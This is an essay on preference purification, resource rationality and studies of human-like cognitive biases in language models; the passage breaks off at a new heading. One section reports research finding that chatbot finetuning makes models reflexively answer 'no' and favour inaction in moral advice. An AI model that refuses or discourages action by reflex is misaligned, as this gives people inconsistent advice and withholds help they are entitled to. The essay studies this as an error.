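All of these tests assume that people have true preferences, which errors hide. Economists who try to recover these preferences often remove the effect of the errors and treat what is left as what the person really wants. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this method preference purification.

For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about health risks. For cases where the answers contradict one another, Wakker and other economists proposed fitting prospect theory to them, then resetting the weighting of probabilities and losses to the neutral values of expected utility theory. The doctor would follow the corrected model. Wakker therefore does not think that accurate descriptions of people's choices are automatically good guides to their welfare.

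*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) argues that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden point out that psychology explains the shell's errors, but nobody explains how the agent inside arrives at consistent preferences. They see no reason to assume that this agent exists.

One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, so the difference is hard to justify. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

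Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and ask whether this improved Joe would still be swayed by the display. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. But these facts may not determine which is better for him overall, and if they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the one that catches his eye. He could invent a fixed ranking, but it would be arbitrary, and no one could discover it by studying the ordinary Joe.

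The same difficulty arises with the Allais paradox. Savage at first made the choices that violate his own axioms. He then rewrote the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, saw that 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he chose, and concluded that those tickets should not matter. He could reasonably say he had found an error. Someone else could look at the same tickets and keep both original choices, and it is not clear what fact she would have missed.

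Infante and colleagues accept that some choices have a clear right answer. If two companies sell identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made an error, because the prices rank the offers regardless of what she thinks of them. Choices between Oprea's mirrors are similar, since more money is better than less. Choices between lotteries are more like the mug example. An error in the mirrors can therefore be indisputable, but it doesn't show how much risk a person ought to take.

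Hausman replied, and in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) Infante and colleagues conceded that he did not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. Hausman takes preferences to be judgments about what is better all things considered, and he denies that sound reasoning must always produce a preference. According to *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2023), the critique has not persuaded the economists who practice purification.

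They have a reasonable defense, at least for simple cases. A correction need not rely on a hidden rational agent if the person would accept it after learning the relevant facts. Someone who valued a mirror at $18 can learn that it pays $22.50 and change her answer. The defense is weaker for the mug, because a student who learns both groups' valuations may not know which to adopt.

Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful and asks how economists can then measure people's welfare without imposing their own views. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes the choice economists face between insisting that true preferences do not depend on context and respecting what consumers choose. Doing both is hard when choices change with the context.

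Bernheim and Rangel take a more modest approach, which Infante and colleagues also discuss. They discard choices that people made with impaired attention or understanding, and rank two options only if the remaining choices agree in every context. Otherwise, they are prepared "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". For a student whose valuations match the two medians, their method ranks a mug above $3 and below $8, but does not rank it against $5. An algorithm that infers goals from choices could fit a single price to the same data, but that price would depend on how many choices came from each context.

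## Whether a shortcut that suits people also suits a machine

Suppose researchers establish that a human bias is not a preference, and that it comes from a shortcut that is sensible for people. It is tempting to conclude that an AI should keep the shortcut. A short argument shows why that doesn't follow:

1. Whether a shortcut is a good one depends on a budget, an environment and goals.
2. Machines differ from people in how much time, computation and communication they have.
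3. A machine that copies human answers takes over the effects of a shortcut without the conditions that justified it.

The fact that a bias is sensible in people is no reason for a machine to have it. There may be another reason for a machine to use the same shortcut, but developers have to look for it in the machine's own situation.

People who answer the bat-and-ball puzzle without checking their quick answer may be following a good policy. But a language model can check the sum in a line or two of extra text, so the same habit is a defect in the model.

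### The argument from different budgets

In the earlier example of mental sampling, a person who loses 0.05 per sample does best to take only one. For a machine that loses only 0.001 per sample, the best number is 31, which makes it right 99% of the time instead of 70%. Its net score is then 0.959, compared with 0.699 if it stopped after one sample as the person does.

Limited foresight can also justify a bias. In his 2019 talk, Griffiths described people who make career choices that matter for 20 years but can plan only about five years ahead. They do better if they overestimate the chance of good events, because accurate estimates would lead them to pass up unlikely opportunities whose large benefits come after the fifth year. A machine that can plan all 20 years already takes those benefits into account, so optimism would distort its choices.

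Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces many features of human thought to three limitations. People have limited time, so they have to learn from a lifetime of less than a million hours. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. They also have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. This last limitation makes the other two worse, since a person who is short of time cannot add a second brain.

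Machines don't face these limitations in the same form. Griffiths estimates that the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take one person more than 5,000 years to read aloud without a break. When a problem takes too long, developers can often add processors. They can also copy what one machine has learned to another, so the learning isn't lost if the first machine is destroyed.

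Some machines do face all three limitations. A space probe has to act on its own, with little power and a slow link to Earth, and Griffiths expects it to need some of the same abilities as people. Human shortcuts might suit the probe, but only because its limitations resemble human ones.

Copying human answers ignores whether the shortcuts behind them suit a machine. Preference training rewards a model for giving answers that people prefer, not for saving time as their shortcuts do. A model can write several pages of reasoning and still give the mistaken answer that a hurried rater would choose.

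However, a model trained on people's answers doesn't copy every effect of their shortcuts. If each person acts on a single sample and 70% choose correctly, a model that learns the most common answer will be right almost every time. But a model can still learn errors that people share. In the earlier $99 gamble, people who each imagined one outcome would put the 10% chance of winning at 84% on average, and a model trained to predict their average answer would learn 84%.

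Labeling a bias as an error may not stop a model from copying it either. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, showed loss aversion even after reading scientific texts that described it as a bias.

### Machine budgets and adaptive effort

Machine computation is cheap but not free. For a company that answers a billion questions a day, an extra tenth of a cent per answer adds $1 million to the daily cost. Additional computation also brings diminishing returns. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) measured how far models' answers fell short of the best available by a given standard, such as correctness or a judge's preference. Longer reasoning narrowed the gap, but by less and less. Sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer also helped,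 much as extra samples do in the example above.

Qian and He compared smaller models with a far larger one that stood in for an ideal reasoner. On one set of conversations, the largest model scored 0.71, while a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 0.49 and another with 72 billion scored 0.59. Part of the gap may reflect less stored knowledge in the smaller models rather than less computation.

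If machines have budgets, they may need shortcuts of their own, and they may already adapt their effort. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested this with 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle listed several on-off variables and the results of trials, and the model had to find the two variables that determined the result. It could test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and cross off the pairs each one ruled out. The first method requires tracking only one pair at a time, while the second requires tracking every pair that remains, and there are 3 pairs among three variables but 120 among sixteen.

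With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number of variables grew, they increasingly switched to crossing off. They switched less often when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on" (XOR) or its opposite, and the Qwen models hardly switched for these rules. The two models trained specifically for reasoning stayed almost perfectly accurate. Hu and colleagues plotted the length of the text one of these two produced, which grew steadily with the number of variables and trials and was greater for XOR puzzles. They conclude that resource rationality can emerge without any training reward for saving computation.

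That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A puzzle with more pairs to check takes more text under almost any method, so longer answers don't show that a model has balanced accuracy against computation. Hu and colleagues themselves suggest instead that the models write more because they track intermediate results poorly.

Their explanation for the XOR puzzles is also incomplete. They say that crossing off helps less there because a single trial rules out less, but an XOR trial often rules out more. If half of sixteen variables are on, an XOR trial leaves 56 or 64 of the 120 pairs. When the rule is "both are on", a positive trial leaves 28 pairs and the more common negative trial leaves 92. The difficulty is more likely that an XOR trial never rules out any single variable, so the model has to keep a long list of pairs. The switching still looks like a sensible response to the puzzles,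 but researchers would have to measure how much computation each method takes to show that it is the best one.

On some tasks, models also tend to work longer on problems that people find hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports this match for problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts, after allowing for question length. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), the larger of two models wrote more for sums that involve carrying, whether its reasoning setting was low, medium or high. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match for tasks with invented words. Even a close match would not mean that people and models have similar resource limits, because a longer sum takes more steps for both, however much time or effort each step requires.

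### Retrieved answers and shared limits

Models may sometimes avoid the work that makes people take shortcuts. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that in well-known games models retrieve answers where people compute them. In one such game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average is 50 and the best choice is about 33. If the others have worked this out too, the best choice is about 22, and so on down to 0, the answer in game theory. People typically take only one or two of these steps, but a model that has read the solution can answer 0 without taking any.

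The experiments that Teo collects only partly support the claim that models retrieve textbook answers. In the number game, models choose closer to the textbook answer than people do. But in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook answer is to betray the other player, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Retrieving the textbook answer would have made the model cooperate less than people. Teo offers no new data and accepts that newer reasoning models do compute their answers. Teo predicts that these models' errors will depend on computing power and the length of text they can handle, rather than on human memory or emotion.

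If Teo is right about retrieval, a model gains even less from effort-saving shortcuts in familiar games, because recalling a wrong answer is no faster than recalling the right one.

*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) challenges the premise that machines and people have different limits. Most language models process text in order, so each word can affect how the model processes later words but not earlier ones. Wu and colleagues argue that this gives early information an unavoidable advantage, and that human memory has a similar constraint. In their experiment with 289 people, an irrelevant number influenced estimates more when it came before the background information than after it.

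The proof that order must matter assumes that a model's output depends on the position of words, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It also doesn't show that the effect must be large. The tests used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

A model can also reduce anchoring by judging the same items in several orders, with no memory of its earlier attempts, and averaging the results. People can't do this because they remember the items from the first reading. Three items have only six possible orders. For longer lists, the formula that Wu and colleagues give implies that averaging over 2,500 random orders reduces the typical remaining error to one percentage point, even in the worst case. So even if anchoring has the same cause in people and machines, it is harder to justify in a machine wherever the extra runs are practical.

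### When less information gives a better answer

All the shortcuts so far save time or effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue for less-is-more effects, in which a simple rule would be worth using even if thinking took no time or effort.

One such rule is tallying, which counts the cues in favor of each option and ignores how reliable each cue is. Another is take-the-best, which checks cues from most to least reliable and decides on the first one that favors either option. Gigerenzer and Brighton review tests of both rules on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had more dropouts. On average, both predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a weight for every cue. Experts had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. It also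 used only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression.

The explanation is a formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here means the difference between the truth and what a learner would conclude on average, over many samples of data. Variance is how much the learner's conclusions change from one sample to another. Noise is the randomness that nobody could predict. A flexible method has little bias because it can fit almost any pattern, but it also fits the accidents of a particular sample, which raises its variance.

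Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of different complexity to random samples of 30 days from a year of London temperatures. The more complex the curve, the better it fitted those days, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the temperatures on the other days.

The effect of more data is easy to calculate in a made-up case. The owner of a new café wants to estimate how many bowls of soup it sells on an average day. A rule of thumb says 20, and the true average is 22, so the rule has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. Daily sales have a variance of 40, so the average of *n* days of sales has no bias and a variance of 40/*n*. The owner can also combine the two, and the best weight for the data is

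w = 4 / (4 + 40/n)

The expected squared errors of the estimates are:

| Days of data | Rule of thumb only | Data only | Best combination | Weight on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 33% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 91% |

With five days of data, the owner does better using the rule of thumb alone than the data alone. After 100 days, the rule of thumb has ten times the error of an estimate based on the data. Combining the two is always best, but the owner needs some idea of how wrong such rules of thumb usually are to decide how much weight to give each.

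Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, found the same pattern in real data. In predictions of house prices, take-the-best did better than regression after 20 training cases and worse after 100. Parpart and colleagues also proved that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of Bayesian learning. They start from ridge regression, which picks the cue weights *w* that minimize

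Σ(actual − predicted)² + θ Σw²

θ sets the strength of the prior, which is what the learner assumes before seeing any data. At θ = 0, the method is ordinary regression. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the learner already knows which way each cue points. Under that assumption, as the prior becomes stronger, the data have less influence on the cues' relative weights, until every cue counts equally, which is tallying. On all 20 data sets, a prior of medium strength predicted better than either extreme.

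So the simple rules did well because they build in good assumptions, and a learner can keep those assumptions without discarding information. But the learner has to choose the strength of the prior before knowing which strength will predict best, and that is hard with few data. Simple rules can also keep their lead as the data increase. When Brighton reanalyzed a test that asked which of two cities is larger, take-the-best stayed ahead of its more complex rivals at every sample size tested.

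This case for simple rules fits the argument from different budgets, because data are part of a budget. Tallying helps a person or machine that has seen few cases. It loses its advantage as cases accumulate, and machines often have far more cases than people do.

Machines can also avoid overfitting without being simple. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) analyzes a small neural network whose error on new cases peaks when it has just enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly. As the network grows beyond that point, its bias and variance both fall. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), large models can generalize well because of soft inductive biases. An inductive bias is anything besides the data that leads a learner to one conclusion rather than another, and a soft one favors some solutions without ruling out the rest.

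A machine can acquire such a bias from experience with other problems, and Griffiths compares evolution to this kind of advance training. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe a model trained this way for small tables of data in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. But *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found that older methods do as well on medical records.

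Human shortcuts can supply useful inductive biases too. *Robust priors for regularized regression* describes a method that first fits tallying or take-the-best to the data, then runs a regression that pulls its weights toward the heuristic's answer. This seems better than copying the shortcut outright, because the machine benefits from it when data are scarce and can move away from it given enough contrary evidence.

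### Working with people who take shortcuts

Many machines deal with people and may do better if they account for people's shortcuts. In a game where the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins, a machine that plays the textbook answer of 0 will usually lose to people. If the others' guesses average 27, the winning number is about 18. To find it, the machine has to predict how many steps of reasoning people take, but it doesn't have to limit its own reasoning to the same number.

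*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tested a similar idea in versions of chess that pair a strong player with a weaker one. Engines that play nearly perfect chess were poor partners because their designers had not allowed for a partner's mistakes. Agents built to allow for those mistakes did better in the paired games, although they were weaker at ordinary chess. The weaker partners were also chess engines, so the result applies to people only by analogy.

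A machine cannot learn to predict people just by copying how they predict one another. Griffiths reports that expected utility theory describes people's behavior badly but describes well how they expect others to behave. People therefore overestimate how rational others are, and a model that learned this assumption would make the same mistake about its users.

A machine should sometimes give people a simplified answer. A navigation system may find that the fastest route has 14 turns, while a slightly slower one has three. For a driver who has to memorize the directions, the second is probably better. The system can still compare every route before recommending the simpler one. The driver's limited memory affects which answer is useful, but it gives the system no reason to search less.

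### Five kinds of deviation

Developers therefore need to know why people deviate from the classical standard, as well as whether the deviation is sensible. A deviation that shrinks when people have more time or computation probably comes from human limits on those resources. Developers can distinguish a habit that fits another environment from a defect by comparing the human procedure with alternatives under old and new conditions. An inductive bias is useful if it improves predictions from scarce data. A preference is something the person would stand by after understanding the facts.

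The same behavior can have several causes, and preferences are especially easy to misclassify. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other player refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse offers below about 30%. Teo attributes these refusals to limited computation, but seeing that $2 is more than nothing takes very little computation. A dislike of unfair treatment explains them more naturally. The refusals could also be a habit from repeated dealings, where turning down a bad offer may bring a better one next time. In a game that people play only once, that habit would be a leftover from another environment.

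| Kind of deviation | Example | What a machine should do | How sure the classification is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by a human budget | Adjusting too little from an anchor when time is short | Continue until more computation is no longer worth its own cost | Moderate: people adjust more when errors cost them more, but researchers dispute whether they adjust from anchors at all |
| Fitted to another environment | A strong appetite for sugar and fat | Expect the appetite in people, but don't treat it as a guide to their health | High that it does harm today, lower for the evolutionary explanation |
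| Defect | Spending hours on the evidence for only one side | Divide the same effort between both sides | Moderate: it depends on the person wanting the truth |
| Useful inductive bias | Counting all cues equally when data are scarce | Start from equal weights and let the data change them | High for small samples like those in the 20 data sets, uncertain elsewhere |
| Preference | Refusing an unfair offer | Respect it when acting for that person | Moderate: it may be a habit from repeated dealings |

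## The human biases that language models show and their sources

Researchers can test language models with the same questions that reveal biases in people. The answers show that recent models share some human biases, lack others, and have a few of their own.

Most tests compare two versions of one question. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built a widely used set of 30,000 such tests covering 30 biases. In an anchoring test, the model plays a manager who decides how much to allocate to some purpose. The control version simply asks for the amount, while the other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is

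s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_C is the average option chosen in the control version, μ_T is the average in the version designed to trigger the bias, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's. If 11 options run from 0% to 100% and the anchor raises the average answer from 50% to 66%, the score is 0.16.

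### Anchoring and the reversed biases

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, put 30 of these questions, five for each of six biases, to seven models: GPT-5.1 and two versions each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | +0.11 to +0.22 |
| Availability | −0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |
| Escalation of commitment (investing more in a failing plan) | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
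| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Framing (answering differently when only the wording changes) | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 |

All seven models showed anchoring, the only bias in the human direction. The framing effect was the reverse of the human one. Only these two results were statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests.

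Kraishan suggests that preference training may have pushed the models past neutrality, and argues that the choice of questions alone wouldn't make all seven lean the same way. But all seven answered the same questions, so a flaw in how the benchmark words or scores its framing questions would also push them in one direction. The negative loss-aversion scores may not reflect errors, because, as Kraishan points out, a chooser who always took the option with the higher average payoff would get negative scores too.

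Older models' answers look more human in a broader benchmark. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, for eight biases. Depending on the model, 17.8% to 57.3% of answers were consistent with a bias.

But some of those answers are reasonable. In one example, the model has to guess which of two people is a therapist, and choosing the one in dress pants over the one in overalls counts as bias, even though clothes are evidence of a person's occupation. In another, taking 100 coins for certain counts as bias because the alternative gamble pays 150 on average, although the person choosing may dislike risk. Models did particularly badly on these two kinds of question. The method also has no control version, so a model that picked at random between two options would count as biased half the time.

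Order effects are easier to interpret, because the order of two options is unrelated to their quality. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on pairs of options. Order determined the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. On opinion questions, the same models picked the first option 77–79% of the time, against 37% expected by chance. Warnings about bias greatly reduced this preference, but slightly lowered accuracy on judgment tasks such as anchoring.

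### Risky choices depend on the story

According to prospect theory, people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested for this pattern in GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Every scenario had a safe, a moderate and a risky option with equal average payoffs. One version described the options as chances to gain something, and the other as chances to avoid a loss.

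| Scenario | Safe option chosen, gains | Safe option chosen, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route conflict | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

The first three scenarios fit prospect theory, the next two show little effect, and the career scenario reverses the predicted pattern. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in purely mathematical form, the pattern disappeared. He concludes that the models learned it from the language people use about particular situations.

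The largest effect may not be a bias. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied, while in the loss version, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. The options have equal average payoffs in points, but a coach wants to win, and a team that far behind can win only by taking risks. The models may have taken this into account, but the scoring method did not.

### Whether a model's beliefs fit together

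A model could pass every test for a named bias and still hold beliefs that contradict one another or its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for such contradictions with medical cases. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the patient or decline to.

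If a model's stated probability reflects everything it has inferred about the patient, then also knowing its decision should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. It did improve them for all four models on all four sets of cases, and the size of the improvement measures how much information the stated probability left out. Adding the decision reduced prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The average reductions for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning (6%) and DeepSeek-R1 (5%) were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

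Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities agreed with one another. Suppose a model says that 30% of babies with certain symptoms have a fever, that half of those with a fever have an infection, and that 10% of the others do. It should then put the overall chance of infection at

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%

All the models typically missed such totals by more than a simple statistical program did, and none was consistently the best. The decisions of GPT-5 with high reasoning were therefore fairly consistent with its stated beliefs, but those beliefs were not consistent with one another.

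In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found a similar link between beliefs and decisions. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the rest well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time.

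Smolin and Wilder also varied the framing. They told models to act if the probability was above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accept a bet at two-to-one odds, all of which imply the same decision. Weaker models often treated these instructions differently, but the most capable ones did this much less. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Kraishan's large framing scores, because recognizing that two rules are mathematically equivalent is a different task from ignoring the tone of a description.

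### Amplified biases in moral decisions

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models gave more biased moral advice than people did. They compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 in three experiments, then investigated the cause of the bias in a fourth.

In the first experiment described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), language models and 285 people representative of the US population responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices or allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in the group dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger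 omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

The second experiment, with 474 people, used reworded dilemmas to check whether answers stayed the same when only the form of the question changed. The omission bias appeared again. Most models also showed a new bias toward answering "no" whatever the question was, so they could advise against doing something and also against not doing it. The third experiment, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

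404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that when helping others required action, people and models both chose to help about half the time. When helping required only carrying on as before, people still helped about half the time, but the models helped 99.25% of the time on average. In the Reddit dilemmas, switching between "yes" and "no" forms of a question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

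Omission bias may not be an error, because many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The yes–no bias is an error on any moral view, since an action can't be both wrong to do and wrong not to do just because the question was reworded.

Newer models still have problems of this kind, but the causes vary. A model that says "no" both when asked if it approves of an action and when asked if it opposes it might be avoiding the word "yes", picking whichever option comes last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possibilities by varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels. The study covered ten models, 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million answers.

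On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a yes–no bias of −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the position of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08 on the same test, but when letters replaced "yes" and "no", it had a bias of +0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. An aversion to the word "yes" may have canceled this bias in the original test.

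Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. These decisions agreed well with the models' ratings of each course of action (a typical correlation of 0.87). Much of the yes–no bias therefore comes from the answer format, and an evaluator can partly avoid it by not asking for a yes or no.

### Pretraining, finetuning or chance

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) names three sources of bias in language models: the text used in pretraining, the design of the network, and later training on human judgments. Chance could also bias a model, because training includes random choices such as the order of the examples.

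Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of finetuning and chance. They used two small open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published their training data. OLMo's finetuning data came from Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5's came from Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks.

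To measure the effect of chance, they first finetuned each model three times on its own data, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. Scores on 32 biases varied a little more between runs than scores on a general knowledge test. Some biases almost disappeared in one run and were strong in another. The average of the three runs partly matched the bias pattern of the developers' own finetuned version, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

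Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the data, finetuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. This gave four combinations of model and data. If finetuning data cause the biases, models with the same data should have similar biases. If pretraining causes them, models should keep their biases when the data change. Itzhak and colleagues listed each model's 32 scores and calculated the distance between the lists:

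| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 12% |
| Finetuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 4% |
| Random assignment | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1% |

Pretraining mattered more than finetuning data, although models within a group still differed considerably. The same result appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had finetuned.

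The evidence for pretraining as the cause is weaker than the title suggests. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and network design, so models finetuned from the same pretrained model share more than its training text. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues adjusted only a limited set of added parameters and used a fraction of the Flan data, which may have limited how much finetuning could change the biases. They also didn't use preference training.

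Finetuning still had large effects on individual biases. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically valid arguments, T5's score went from −0.03 before finetuning to +0.50 afterward, while OLMo's went from +0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most versions of each model stayed biased in the same direction. So the bias barely showed before finetuning, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction.

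This helps reconcile the result with the fourth experiment by Cheung and colleagues, which pointed to finetuning. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot made from it, and Centaur, a version finetuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. Pretraining may have made these biases easy to acquire, but they appeared only with chatbot training. The experiment covered only one family of models and doesn't show which part of the chatbot training was responsible.

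People barely show the yes–no bias, so it can't simply be copied from raters' own errors. It may come from preference training. Raters see only one wording of a question at a time, so they wouldn't notice that the model gives contradictory advice when the wording changes. If they slightly preferred cautious answers, training could turn that preference into a tendency to say "no". Maier, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such biases and that developers need to test for consistency.

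Models can also copy human biases from what they read in a prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave models reports of experiments in which people were loss averse, and the models became about equally loss averse whether the experiment had more than 10,000 participants or fewer than 50. A learner who treated the reports as evidence would have given more weight to the larger experiment. The models copied the bias less when doing so meant choosing options with a lower average payoff, but they still copied it.

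### Whether more reasoning reduces bias

Resource rationality suggests a test of where a bias comes from. If the bias shrinks when a model does more reasoning, limited computation may be the cause. If it persists, the model probably copied it.

Kraishan tried this with the six biases described above, allowing models up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write.) Claude and GPT-5.1 also answered with no reasoning. The models did not use these allowances as intended, so Kraishan counted the tokens they actually produced. In this table, bias means the size of the score whichever direction it goes:

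| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Change in bias per doubling of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 to 620 | +0.003 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 or about 118 | +0.008 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 to 1,617 | +0.003 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 to 1,440 | −0.066 |

None of the models became reliably less biased. In one analysis, GPT-5.1's average bias rose slightly with reasoning on, from 0.24 to 0.30, but other analyses of the same data found no reliable change. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote about as much under every limit, so their results are only a weak test of the idea.

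The most informative result is for Claude, where Kraishan found that anchoring was as strong with the most reasoning as with none. If anchoring happened because a model stops adjusting too soon, and each 100 tokens of reasoning closed half the remaining gap, less than 2% of the effect would be left after 600 tokens. The result therefore counts against a simple account based on limited computation, although a test with five anchoring questions could easily miss a modest decline. Asking models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring by about a tenth, which was just short of statistical significance.

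Evidence on whether reasoning reduces framing effects is mixed. According to Kraishan, Knipper and colleagues found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models but showed no similar advantage on other biases. Because these comparisons are between different models, something other than reasoning could explain the results. Payne tested reasoning more directly by comparing Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. On a scale where 2 is the largest possible effect, reasoning reduced the framing effect from 1.80 to 1.68 in the championship game and from 0.64 to 0.56 in the border dispute. In the career scenario, the reversed effect grew slightly, from 0.56 to 0.60.

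In other tests, more reasoning did help. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how models' own values bias their answers. Setting models to a higher reasoning effort reduced this bias in two tasks, one about a bet for charity and one about choosing activities.

A correlation between longer reasoning and less bias can mislead, as another result from the same paper shows. When Claude Opus 4.7 estimated quantities, its longer answers were less biased on eight of nine questions. But most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on what they treated as the bad side of a threshold, and they then seem to have anchored on that estimate, which made the final answer look less biased. The first estimate could therefore explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias. To avoid this problem, researchers have to set the reasoning effort themselves, as in the charity and activities tasks.

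Huang's tests of moral questions also varied reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5 had several format biases without extended reasoning, but all of them were small at the maximum effort setting. GPT-5.6-Luna's bias toward affirming the proposal remained at every setting.

A bias that persists with more reasoning may not be copied from people. For example, people show little yes–no bias, so Luna is unlikely to have learned its bias by imitating them. Network design or preference training could also produce a bias that more reasoning doesn't remove. A bias might also shrink because a model with more room to write recalls the textbook answer to a famous puzzle. Researchers could check for this by using unfamiliar problems and testing whether the bias declines gradually, as the theory predicts.

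Kraishan's experiment also did not include the important bias of base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case.

### What similar answers reveal about mechanism

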